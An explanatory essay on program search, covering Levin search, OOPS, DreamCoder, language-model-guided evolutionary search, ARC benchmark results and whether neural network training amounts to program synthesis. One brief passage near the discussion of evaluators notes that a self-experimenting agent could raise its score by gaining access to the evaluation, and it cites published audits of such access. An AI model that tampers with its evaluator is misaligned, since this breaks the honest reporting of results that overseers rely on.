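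The law does not cover methods that infer structure from the data, but Silva shows that one of them, backward propagation, misses almost all the sequences that some program structures can produce. This method, which Silva's system uses, works out how a program's operations connect without using any scores, and runs in polynomial time. Silva also proves that, if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method has gaps of this kind. For any such method, there is a family of targets that each have a short, fast program, but the method fails to find one for almost all of them.

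### The programs that Silva's engine found

Silva tested OMNIS, a program-search engine, on 3,914 candidate sequences. Some were integer sequences from a public encyclopedia, reduced to small alphabets. Others were step counts from variants of the Collatz problem, and the rest were outputs of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a simple local rule. The engine had ten minutes for each sequence on an ordinary Apple computer. A search counted as a success only if the program it found was shorter than the observed data and a weighted vote of the programs that fitted the data predicted every term of a hidden continuation.

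The engine found programs for 2,383 of the 3,914 sequences, or 61%. But many of the sequences were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%. The difference comes mostly from the automata. The engine found programs for 244 of the 256 simplest rules, but those rules produce only 35 different sequences, of which it solved 29.

As a check, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences. The engine reported no success on the 201 that looked thoroughly random after shuffling. It accepted six of the others, all nearly constant or strongly biased.

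OMNIS's most striking result is for Rule 30, an automaton whose central column looks chaotic. From 375 terms, the engine found a 74.5-bit program and correctly predicted the next 125 terms. At a trillion steps a second, Levin search would need more than 800,000 years to find a program of that length, even if the program ran for only 1,000 steps. OMNIS was far quicker because it searches only a few restricted families of programs, in a language with suitable instructions. Rule 30 was one of the 14 targets Silva used while developing the engine, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

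The timings are less informative about the lower bound. Every success came at least 13 seconds before the time limit, and only six failures came between the slowest successes and the limit. Silva sees this as the sharp divide that exponential search time would produce, but concedes that the engine's internal deadlines affect the times. Longer programs took longer to find, mainly because the engine tries its strategies in a fixed order.

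### Ways around worst-case hardness

Some writers use complexity theory to argue that artificial intelligence can never do much better than people. They say most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so a much more capable machine could handle only slightly larger problems and would gain little. Branwen rejects each step of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Nathan Myhrvold, who makes the argument, mentions chess and Go as the successes of AI so far. Branwen replies that these games have the same kind of computational hardness that the argument says should protect people from competition.

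Hardness theorems usually concern solving every instance of a general problem exactly, but a practical agent often doesn't need exact answers or a method that works on every instance. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but people have found exact solutions for instances with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. Changing the problem can also help. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can navigate if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

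Branwen adds that two agents facing the same exponential growth can still differ greatly, because one may have better or more hardware. Such an advantage helps much less in a blind search through programs, such as Levin's. Branwen replies that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016, the best chess program had an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Branwen calculates that it would therefore win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

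Some of these workarounds don't help with cryptographic data. Considering only typical cases doesn't help, because a pseudorandom function is hard to predict for typical keys. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either, because an efficient learner can't get even slightly more than half the outputs right. Changing the problem does work. For example, a stolen key supplies the information that a search would otherwise have to find. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency steals private keys, intercepts computers in the mail and taps cables.

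Branwen's conclusion and the theorems are compatible. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict all data that have short, fast generators. An agent can be much more capable than a person without predicting all such data, so the theorems don't imply the low limit on machines' abilities that Myhrvold and others infer. But Branwen's examples don't show that useful programs are easy to find, because they come mostly from problems where partial progress improves the score. Swapping two stops on a tour of a million cities changes its length slightly, so a computer can improve the route a little at a time. A program with one wrong instruction may print nothing right, so its score doesn't show that the rest is correct.

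## Searching with learned guesses and program libraries

When the score gives no guidance, a search can still be quick if it tries the right program early. Levin search tries short programs first, which amounts to giving a program of ℓ bits a probability of 2^(−ℓ), but other probabilities also work. If the right program p has probability P(p) and the search spends that share of its time on p, the search finishes after about t/P(p) steps, where t is the number of steps needed to run and check p. Doubling the right program's probability therefore halves the expected search time.

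### What a better guess is worth

Suppose the program we need has 20 instructions, each chosen from a list of 32. A search that picks instructions at random has a 2^(−100) chance of getting them all right on each try. If a model trained on similar programs instead gives the right instruction a one-in-four chance at every step, it still gets most instructions wrong, but the chance of getting the whole program right rises to 2^(−40).

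| Chance of each right instruction | Probability of the whole program | Average number of programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 2^(−100) | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1 in 4 | 2^(−40) | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 1 in 2 | 2^(−20) | 1 million |
| 3 in 4 | 2^(−8.3) | 315 |

Raising the probability of guessing the right program from 2^(−100) to 2^(−40) cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of 2^60, or about 10^18, the same reduction as knowing 60 of the program's 100 bits in advance. Good guesses take longer to produce than random ones, but even if each try took a million times longer, the search would finish about a trillion times sooner.

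A guesser can also slow the search, because its probabilities add up to one and raising some lowers others. If misleading examples lead it to give each right instruction only one chance in 64, the search takes a million times longer than random guessing. If the search splits its time equally between the guesser and random guessing, it takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would alone.

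In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if it never spends more time on a candidate than the candidate's probability times the total search time. He accepts a search that falls short of this by a small factor, such as 8. The definition takes the probabilities as given, so how well a bias-optimal search performs depends on the knowledge used to set them.

### Restricted languages and reused solutions

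The simplest way to make a program more probable is to exclude other programs from the search. If we know that a task needs only 8 of the 32 instructions, a language with just those 8 shortens the 20-instruction program from 100 bits to 60. But the designer has to know which instructions the task needs before the search begins. If the language lacks one of them, the search has to build it from the others, which makes the program longer. If that isn't possible, the search can't solve the task.

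A search can also learn from its own successes, as Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a simple version that raised a program's probability whenever the program solved a problem and lowered the probabilities of the alternatives. It solved some problems that standard learning methods failed to solve, but Schmidhuber saw two faults in it. What it learned from one problem could slow it down on the next, and its rule for changing the probabilities couldn't improve with experience.

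He also wanted constants small enough for a real computer, and he quotes a remark of Levin's: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, takes a series of tasks and works as follows:

1. The computer starts to run a program while the program is still only a few instructions long. It adds another instruction whenever the program asks for one.
2. When a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it. Later programs can use the frozen code, or copy it and edit the copy, but they can't change the original.
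3. On the next task, half the search time goes to extensions of the latest successful program. The other half goes to new programs.
4. Any program may contain instructions that change the probabilities of the instructions after it.

An extension needs testing only on the new task, because the frozen part still solves the earlier ones without the added code. A new program meant to replace the frozen part has to solve every task so far. If the old solutions are useless, half the time still goes to searching for a fresh solution to the new task, so trying to reuse them at most doubles the search time.

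Schmidhuber's Tower of Hanoi experiment gave the OOPS system 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were easier tasks, which were to print k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30. OOPS took about seven hours on an ordinary PC to find a program that does this for any k. The other 30 were Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 30 disks. The shortest solution to the 30-disk puzzle takes 1,073,741,823 moves.

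The thousandfold speed-up came from reusing old code. OOPS found an opening for its new program that temporarily changed the probabilities of later instructions, which made the rest of the program much easier to find. In this experiment, the search therefore improved its own bias. But Schmidhuber supplied much of the knowledge. He provided instructions for defining functions that call themselves and instructions specific to the puzzle, and he set the ones-and-twos task first to teach the system about recursion.

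### Naming the useful parts

Two programs may share a useful part even if neither program as a whole helps with the next task. Suppose a language has 16 instructions, so each takes four bits, and an 80-bit solution of 20 instructions contains the same five-instruction routine three times. If we add the routine to the language as a single new instruction, the solution shrinks to eight instructions, each chosen from 17, or about 33 bits. A search would find it roughly 170 trillion times sooner. The new instruction also makes programs that don't use it slightly longer in bits, so one with 20 instructions takes about 3.4 times longer to find.

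*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that builds up such a library for itself. It alternates between a waking phase and two kinds of sleep:

- **Waking:** The system searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network looks at the task and suggests which library functions are likely to help.
- **Sleep that extends the library:** The system looks through the programs it has found and turns useful shared pieces into new functions.
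- **Sleep that trains the network:** The system makes up programs from its library, treats each as the answer to an imaginary task, and trains the network to guess the program from the task.

A library function is equally short for every task, but the network can make it probable for one task and improbable for another. *DreamCoder* reports applications in eight domains. The system can't extract shared pieces from solutions it hasn't found, so the first tasks must be easy enough to solve in the starting language.

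### Language models as guessers

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and one trained on a lot of code assigns high probability to the kinds of programs people write. *The Little Scientist* (2026) credits FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, with pioneering the use of language models in evolutionary searches for mathematical discoveries. FunSearch had a language model modify short pieces of code and used a numerical score to decide which versions to build on. Even so, its search for one mathematical construction went through 2 million programs and cost $800 to $1,400.

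Its successor AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, can modify much larger programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person writes instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores any new version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
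2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model doesn't change during this process. All the information the search gains about the problem is in the database of programs and scores. The model contributes general knowledge of programming, and the evaluator catches its mistakes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search can run for a long time without being misled by the model's false statements, because the score comes from running the program.

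A model's guesses are most valuable when the score gives the search little guidance, such as when a program improves only if five lines change together. A model that has seen similar programs may write all five at once. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) makes the related point that language models can suggest a new kind of move or a new way to start the search, as well as better settings for an existing method.

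That project broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. Its program was a single Python script with no database. In each round, the script called the model once to improve the best solver so far, then checked the result with an independent verifier. The search started from a simple solver that tried many initial arrangements. We can't compare the $28 directly with FunSearch's cost, because the problems were different and the models had improved in the meantime. But the project shows that some useful program searches no longer need elaborate systems.

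Other projects in 2026 gave the model more control. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent built on a language model runs the whole search and a verifier scores the results. The system clears the agent's working text from time to time, which saves money and helps it find new ideas. *The Little Scientist* has its agent predict why each change should help, then shows it how the program did on each test case. The agent used 2,100 calls to the model to reach a top-ranked result on a benchmark. Because each call depends on the results of earlier ones, this kind of search is much harder to run in parallel than an evolutionary search.

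### What the ARC puzzles measure

François Chollet's ARC puzzles, introduced in 2019, allow a rough comparison between searches over explicit programs and other methods. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before some change and the other from after it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules all use basic ideas such as movement and counting. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and a typical attempt takes a little over two minutes.

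A program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid is a natural candidate for the rule. Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest on these puzzles in 2020 with a brute-force search for such programs. Wind wrote a set of grid operations by hand and had a computer try combinations of them, which solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. When ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original set in 2025, its designers removed all the puzzles that brute force could solve.

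By 2024, language models were writing the candidate programs. Ryan Greenblatt had a model generate and refine thousands of programs for each puzzle. Six months later, Jeremy Berman got a higher score at about a fourteenth of the cost by evolving Python programs that a model had written. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of the community leaderboard, lists both results. In the main 2024 contest, the best score on the original puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the contest, was surprised that entries with access to the largest models and 1,000 times the computing budget made similar progress.

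Systems that write no programs have also done well. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network transforms grids directly, without first writing down a rule. The 2025 contest winner, NVARC, was also purely neural. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives its score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Case and Danger's AlexNot, by contrast, contains no neural network. It evolves explicit programs with the help of hand-written pattern-matchers, and scored 13.3% for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. A combination of the two systems scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that each approach gains from the other.

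The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a typical person needs. In March 2026, the best score on ARC Prize's unpublished games was 0.51%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Schema, in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program. It checks the program against everything that has happened in the game, corrects it and uses it to plan. On the published games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it.

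| System | Puzzles | Runs explicit programs | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | 43.0% | $40,000 |
| Berman, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | 53.6% | $2,900 |
| Vakde | ARC-AGI-1, published | No | 44% | $0.67 |
| Case and Danger | ARC-AGI-2, published | Yes | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | No | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema | ARC-AGI-3, published | Yes | 95.4% | – |
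| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, unpublished | No | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Schema's gain doesn't all come from writing programs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. Zeng and colleagues also replayed any game that scored below 80, with Sol set to think for longer, and kept the better result. But Schema's gain was sevenfold, so the programs probably helped too.

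A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, then played without running programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It wrote the notes in a compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which was not run as code. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs. For a maze game, it first wrote a route-finder, then programs to handle combat and moving guards, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

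At its highest setting, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the typical person, so it wasn't solving the games by trying random moves. If it was searching, it did so mostly in its own reasoning. We can't tell from the results whether that reasoning amounts to a search over programs, but they show that a system can solve these games without writing and testing explicit programs.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, so it is unclear how much of Chen's score came from explicit programs. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning and 70.3% when it had only its notes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with notes alone, at 81.2%.

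### Achille and Soatto's measure of learning

Achille and Soatto extend Levin's guarantee to agents that reason in words. A language model produces a chain of reasoning piece by piece, partly at random, so the same question can lead to many different chains. Each complete chain h has a length T(h) and a probability ν(h) under the model.

The length alone is a misleading measure of how long the search takes. Suppose a task is to find a 40-bit password and nothing works better than trying them all. An agent could guess the first 30 bits and try every possibility for the other ten. A successful chain then has only 1,024 steps, but the guess is right about once in a billion attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore divide length by probability and take the lowest value among the chains that reach the answer:

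proper time = min T(h) / ν(h).

For the password, this gives 2^40 steps no matter how many bits the agent guesses. If a chain has probability 2^(−ℓ), its proper time is 2^ℓ × T(h), which has the same form as Levin's bound.

The agent needs a search procedure around the model to achieve this time. One such procedure keeps many unfinished chains and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. It reaches the answer within about twice the proper time. Letting the model finish each chain before starting the next can take far longer, because even a small chance of an endless chain makes the average time infinite. Stopping and restarting on a suitable schedule avoids this problem but increases the search time by a logarithmic factor.

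Proper time gives an exact form to their main theorem, that shared information saves search time. For past data D, it is

log2 (search time before learning / search time after learning) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D),

where ℓ(h) is −log2 of the solution's probability before learning and ℓ(h | D) is the same quantity afterwards. The difference is the shared information, which is 100 − 40 = 60 bits in the example with 20 instructions. The data can be a training set, documents the agent looks up or a hint in the prompt.

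The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent has a checker that can test any proposed answer.
- It runs an efficient search procedure of the kind described above.
- Learning changes the probability of the successful chain but not its length.
- Only one successful chain matters. Achille and Soatto say that their results extend to tasks with many.

They acknowledge that the theorem follows from the definition of proper time by simple algebra. The theorem measures the value of knowledge in search time but doesn't provide a method for acquiring that knowledge. If training makes the solution less probable, the difference is negative and the search slows down.

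If some process generates past and future tasks independently, solutions to past tasks can save at most about as many bits on a new task as the shortest description of that process contains. If 50 bits describe the whole process, a saving of 60 bits is impossible. Solomonoff's prior has a very short definition, so if it had generated the tasks, old solutions would almost never help much with a new one. More generally, a simple world offers little to learn that would speed up future searches, even though it is easy to predict.

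Achille and Soatto argue that human writing is different because it keeps referring to an apparently unlimited stock of facts, some common and many rare. They assume a statistical law under which the useful information keeps growing with the amount of text. From this they estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) need about 100,000 tokens of training text. They admit that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch, which also needs text to learn language and usually has to see a fact more than once to recognise it as useful.

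The theory also implies that an agent can get a perfect score without learning anything, because with a checker and unlimited time it can try every answer until one works. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant and would rather measure success per unit of time or computation. Cost matters for the ARC results for the same reason. Berman scored higher than Greenblatt at a fourteenth of the cost, which is better evidence of improved guesses than the higher score alone, although cheaper models may account for part of the saving.

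### Where the guesses and the score come from

The $28 circle-packing search used a language model that had cost far more to train. The model's training data included programs that people had found through their own searches, and under the theorem, whatever the model learned from them counts as time saved later. Under Silva's conservation law, every hint that shortens a search must also be counted. So the low cost of these searches doesn't mean that good programs are easy to find from scratch, because much of the effort had already gone into writing the code that the models learned from and training the models.

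ARC Prize (2025) wrote of that year's methods for repeatedly improving an answer that "refinement is intelligence", but refinement also requires a way to score each change. In AlphaEvolve, a person writes the evaluator. In a grid puzzle, a program can be scored against the examples, but it can match all of them and still apply the wrong rule to the new grid, just as a rule can fit 1, 4, 9, 16 and then give 49 instead of 25.

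ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, so Schema tests programs for a game's rules against the agent's own experience. A program has to reproduce every change seen so far. This works well because the games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves the program wrong. The test covers only the rules, and the agent still has to work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

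An agent that designs its own experiments could also raise its score by gaining access to the evaluation. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), whose agents design and run experiments, published audits of access to the evaluation along with its code. Achille and Soatto's theorem assumes a reliable checker, and they don't attempt the general case, in which an agent must learn what counts as a good answer while it searches for one.

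## Whether training a neural network is a search over programs

The language models that write candidate programs are the result of a search. A neural network is a large formula built from simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly the units affect one another. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights. It measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

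This procedure doesn't explicitly involve programs. The hypothesis that it is still a search over programs has two parts. One is that the same network can carry out many different algorithms, depending on its weights. The other is that when several of those algorithms fit the training data, gradient descent tends to settle on a simple one. Without that tendency, training could produce a large network that just stores the training examples in a table, which would fit them perfectly but be useless for anything new.

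Furman (2026) argues at length in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that training a neural network is a search over programs. Furman defines a program loosely, as a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Furman also says that many researchers at leading AI companies already hold some version of this view.

### Small circuits in place of short programs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an earlier version of this argument in a lecture at MIT, which the blog post *MIT AGI* (2018) recommends. He grants that finding the shortest program for some data is intractable. Programs are hard to search because a small change to one can completely change what it does. But he argues that if we look for a small circuit instead, we can find the best one using backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent. He regards this as a miracle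 on which the rest of AI depends.

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations without loops. It always finishes after the same number of steps, so a search over circuits never gets stuck on a candidate that runs forever. But a circuit can be much longer than a program that does the same job, because a short program can repeat one instruction a million times, while a circuit needs a separate part for each repetition.

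Taken literally, Sutskever's claim is too strong. If one-way functions exist, a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a small circuit that no efficient training method can find from examples. The claim can hold only for the kinds of problems that people successfully train networks on, and it doesn't explain what those problems have in common.

### What slopes save

When a program fails the test in Levin search, the failure gives no information about which program to try next. Murfet (2018), in *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences, and that there will never be a useful sense in which small changes to programs have small effects. Neural networks are an exception. Murfet also quotes Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, who wrote that they restrict the search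 to "a continuous subset of the program space". A tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the error, so the error has a slope that shows which way to adjust the weight.

Suppose the error is the sum of the squared distances of 100 weights from their best values. A step of the right size halves all the distances at once, so ten steps shrink them about a thousandfold. An exhaustive search to the same precision would have to consider 1,000 values for each weight, or 10^300 combinations. Adjusting one weight at a time would also work in this easy case, but measuring the effect of each weight separately takes one run of the network per weight. Backpropagation finds the slope of the error for every weight with roughly the computation of a few runs, even if there are billions of weights.

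Gradient descent also builds its candidates instead of picking them from a list. Each network is a slightly modified version of the previous one and keeps most of what already works. If every useful part reduces the error by itself, the parts can form one at a time, much as a combination lock is easy to open if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position.

Neural networks can be slow to learn some rules that other algorithms find quickly. In the kind of rule Hirahara uses, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in k hidden positions, out of n bits, is odd. A rule with one wrong position agrees with the right rule on exactly half of all inputs, no better than a coin toss, so the error gives almost no sign that the network is getting close. According to a comment on Furman's essay, a simple network needs roughly n^k steps. With 50 bits, that is 125,000 steps when k is 3 and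 about 10^17 when k is 10. Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly because it doesn't use the error as a guide.

The same commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to make k easy judgements about images and report whether an odd number of them were positive. Training stopped working at about k = 4. When the network also received the right answer to each judgement, training worked up to k = 20. Slopes are therefore most useful when the score reflects progress on the parts of the task.

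### An addition algorithm found inside a network

The clearest evidence that training can find an algorithm comes from a small network that learned to add. In an experiment that Furman describes, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used addition that wraps around at 113, as a clock's hours wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, with error close to the minimum, but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues (2022) were the first to report late jumps of this kind.

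Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network did it. It places the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that each number becomes an angle and adding two numbers means adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once, and on circle k each step from one number to the next covers k times the basic angle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up

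cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the circles it uses. The cosine is 1 on every circle when c is the right answer. For 100 + 50, with circles 1, 17 and 40 chosen as an illustration, some of the scores are:

| Possible answer | Circle 1 | Circle 17 | Circle 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 38 | 1.00 | 0.59 | −0.61 | 0.98 |
| 39 | 0.99 | −0.31 | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 47 | 0.85 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −1.12 |

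It is hard to tell 37 from 38 using Circle 1 alone, but the other circles separate them clearly. Researchers can check this account by disabling parts of the network and seeing what fails.

The training data contained only sums and their answers, but the circular pattern appeared in the weights during training, and only at about the time the network began to get unseen pairs right. So the network replaced something like a table with a general method, although both fitted the training pairs equally well.

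The experiment is weaker evidence that training favours simple algorithms by default. Furman says the switch came from weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps pushing the weights towards zero. The experimenters had therefore built in a pressure towards simplicity, and Furman doesn't know how far the explanation extends to other networks.

### Signs of a preference for simplicity

Larger networks also contain recognisable parts. Olah and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its early units respond to edges and textures, and later units combine the outputs of earlier ones. One unit that responds to dogs' heads gets strong input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, much as a programmer reuses a routine.

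Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained an image network on correctly labelled pictures, and it did well on new ones. They then trained the same network on pictures with random labels. It learned those labels almost perfectly too, though it couldn't predict the labels of new pictures. So the network could have memorised the real labels, but training found a solution that generalised. Furman explains this by arguing that a simple program exists for the real labels but not for the random ones. The result shows that training favours some kind of regularity, but not that it favours shorter programs.

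Part of this preference may come from how weights relate to functions. Take a single unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If the three numbers can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen of these make the unit always give the same output, and the other 11 each compute a different function. A setting picked at random therefore makes the unit constant 59% of the time. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs and only two are constant, so a function picked at random would be constant 12.5% of the time.

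A commenter asked Furman about *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a paper that develops this idea for real networks. Furman agreed that random weights strongly favour simple functions, but called the paper's empirical evidence only okay and had doubts about its interpretation of the theory.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object to measuring simplicity with ordinary file compressors such as LZW. LZW looks for repeated stretches of text, so it would find no pattern in the output of a pseudorandom generator, even though a short program can print that output. A network's bias toward functions that LZW can compress may therefore be only a bias toward repetition.

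Furman also argues from the size of networks. The number of weights needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an error of a tenth and functions of the lowest standard smoothness, each further input multiplies the number of weights by about ten, which makes it impossibly large for an image with a million pixels. But if a small circuit of logic gates can compute a function, a network of moderate size can represent it. Networks can learn from images, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is composition from simple parts, but concedes that the argument doesn't rule out others.

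### What Furman concedes

Cases as clear as modular addition are rare. For most networks, researchers can explain only a small part of how the network works. Furman replies that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, and cites Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran Atari games. The chip ran programs, but studying its transistors one by one didn't reveal them. The comparison shows that an unreadable network may still contain a program. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its supporters can explain away almost any failure to find one.

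A second difficulty is that nobody has a good definition of the program in a given set of weights. If the weights change smoothly until a network that uses one algorithm becomes a network that uses another, its behaviour changes gradually, and there is no obvious point at which the old program ends and the new one begins. Murfet complained in 2018 that there was no proper theory of "spaces" of programs, and Furman says the formal definition the hypothesis needs still doesn't exist.

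The third is the search itself. Levin search may take time exponential in the length of the program, while gradient descent often finds good solutions quickly using only local slopes. Furman suggests that programs with shared parts may lie close together in the space of weights, with simple ones on the way to more complex ones, but calls this speculative. Until someone establishes this or something similar, the hypothesis describes what training finds but doesn't explain why training takes so much less computation than listing programs.

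### Is it more than fitting a function?

One commenter, who had done a doctorate in a program-search laboratory, saw little in the essay beyond the remark that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that the claim was the reverse: fitting a network, which looks like ordinary curve fitting, behaves like a search for simple programs. This is surprising, whereas any search for a program is trivially a search for a function. Fitting a straight line doesn't behave like a program search, because someone has already chosen a narrow family of functions to suit the problem.

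The critic then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", found that it read very differently, and was surprised that anyone doubted its claim. But the critic expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest. This claim is weaker than the comparison with Solomonoff induction suggests, and the evidence fits it better.

Another commenter, Artemy, pointed out that a network with its weights is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture take the same number of bits to write down, so length can't distinguish them. Artemy suggested talking about simple functions instead of short programs, since two networks that compute the same function do equally well on new inputs, however they compute it.

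Furman answered that there is a level between the weights and the function. For example, if some units never switch on, the network works like a smaller one. Two networks can also compute the same function but have different gradients, so further training changes them differently. This is a good reason to talk about programs when explaining how training proceeds, but Artemy is still right that accuracy on new data depends only on the function.

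If a trained network is a program and not just a function, researchers should find reusable parts and intermediate steps inside it, and its accuracy on new data should improve as these form. Networks trained on modular addition fit both predictions.

### Counting the weight settings that behave alike

A network with idle units has many weight settings that behave alike, because changing the idle weights makes no difference. Troiani and Murfet connect this kind of simplicity to Solomonoff's. They consider a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weight settings, giving more influence to those that fit the data, rather than following slopes. Under certain conditions, after n observations its total log loss exceeds that of the best setting by about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

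If every weight has a separate effect, λ is half the number of weights. It can be smaller when many settings of the weights produce the same behavior. Suppose a model has two weights but uses only their product, and the correct product is zero. Then either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1, as if the model had a single weight.

Troiani and Murfet prove that Solomonoff's predictor M does at least about as well as this learner. They build one program that uses random bits to pick a region of the space of weights and prints data from the model at the region's centre. Before each new item, it narrows the region at random as far as necessary. It narrows fast enough that the error in the logarithm of the probability is at most 1/t² for item t. These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the program runs, so it gives any data nearly the same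 probability as the Bayesian learner does, to within a factor of about 5.2. The program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so by domination

loss of M ≤ loss of the best weights + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

Here the logarithms are natural ones, and m is a whole number that also depends on how the well-fitting settings are arranged.

The theorem combines the two notions of simplicity in one formula, but the formula only gives an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. It doesn't imply that a network predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's method. The theorem also concerns Bayesian averaging, which can do things that gradient descent can't. A large enough network has some settings that contain the key of a pseudorandom function. A Bayesian learner would quickly give those settings nearly all the influence, while gradient descent would almost never find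 them. Furman guesses that the Bayesian account is about 80% of the explanation.

### Training on random programs

An experimenter can also put Solomonoff's preference into the training data. Zenil and colleagues describe how Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict sequences generated by universal Turing machines. Grau-Moya's group wanted to do the heavy computation once, during training, and get a network that predicts roughly as Solomonoff's method does.

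The idea works in principle because a forecaster's expected log loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of the source. If the source is a universal machine running random programs, those are the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior. They are uncomputable, so no network can match them exactly, and a real data generator has to stop programs that run too long. The preference for short programs comes from the choice of data, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about networks trained on ordinary text.

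Later papers connect ordinary language models to Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock propose treating transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, as limited approximations to it. Wan and Mei go further, arguing that training a model to predict the next piece of text already approximates Solomonoff induction. They turn the model into a program that prints a given text by adding a compressed record of whatever the model fails to predict. A better model needs a shorter record, which makes the program shorter and gives it more weight in Solomonoff's sum.

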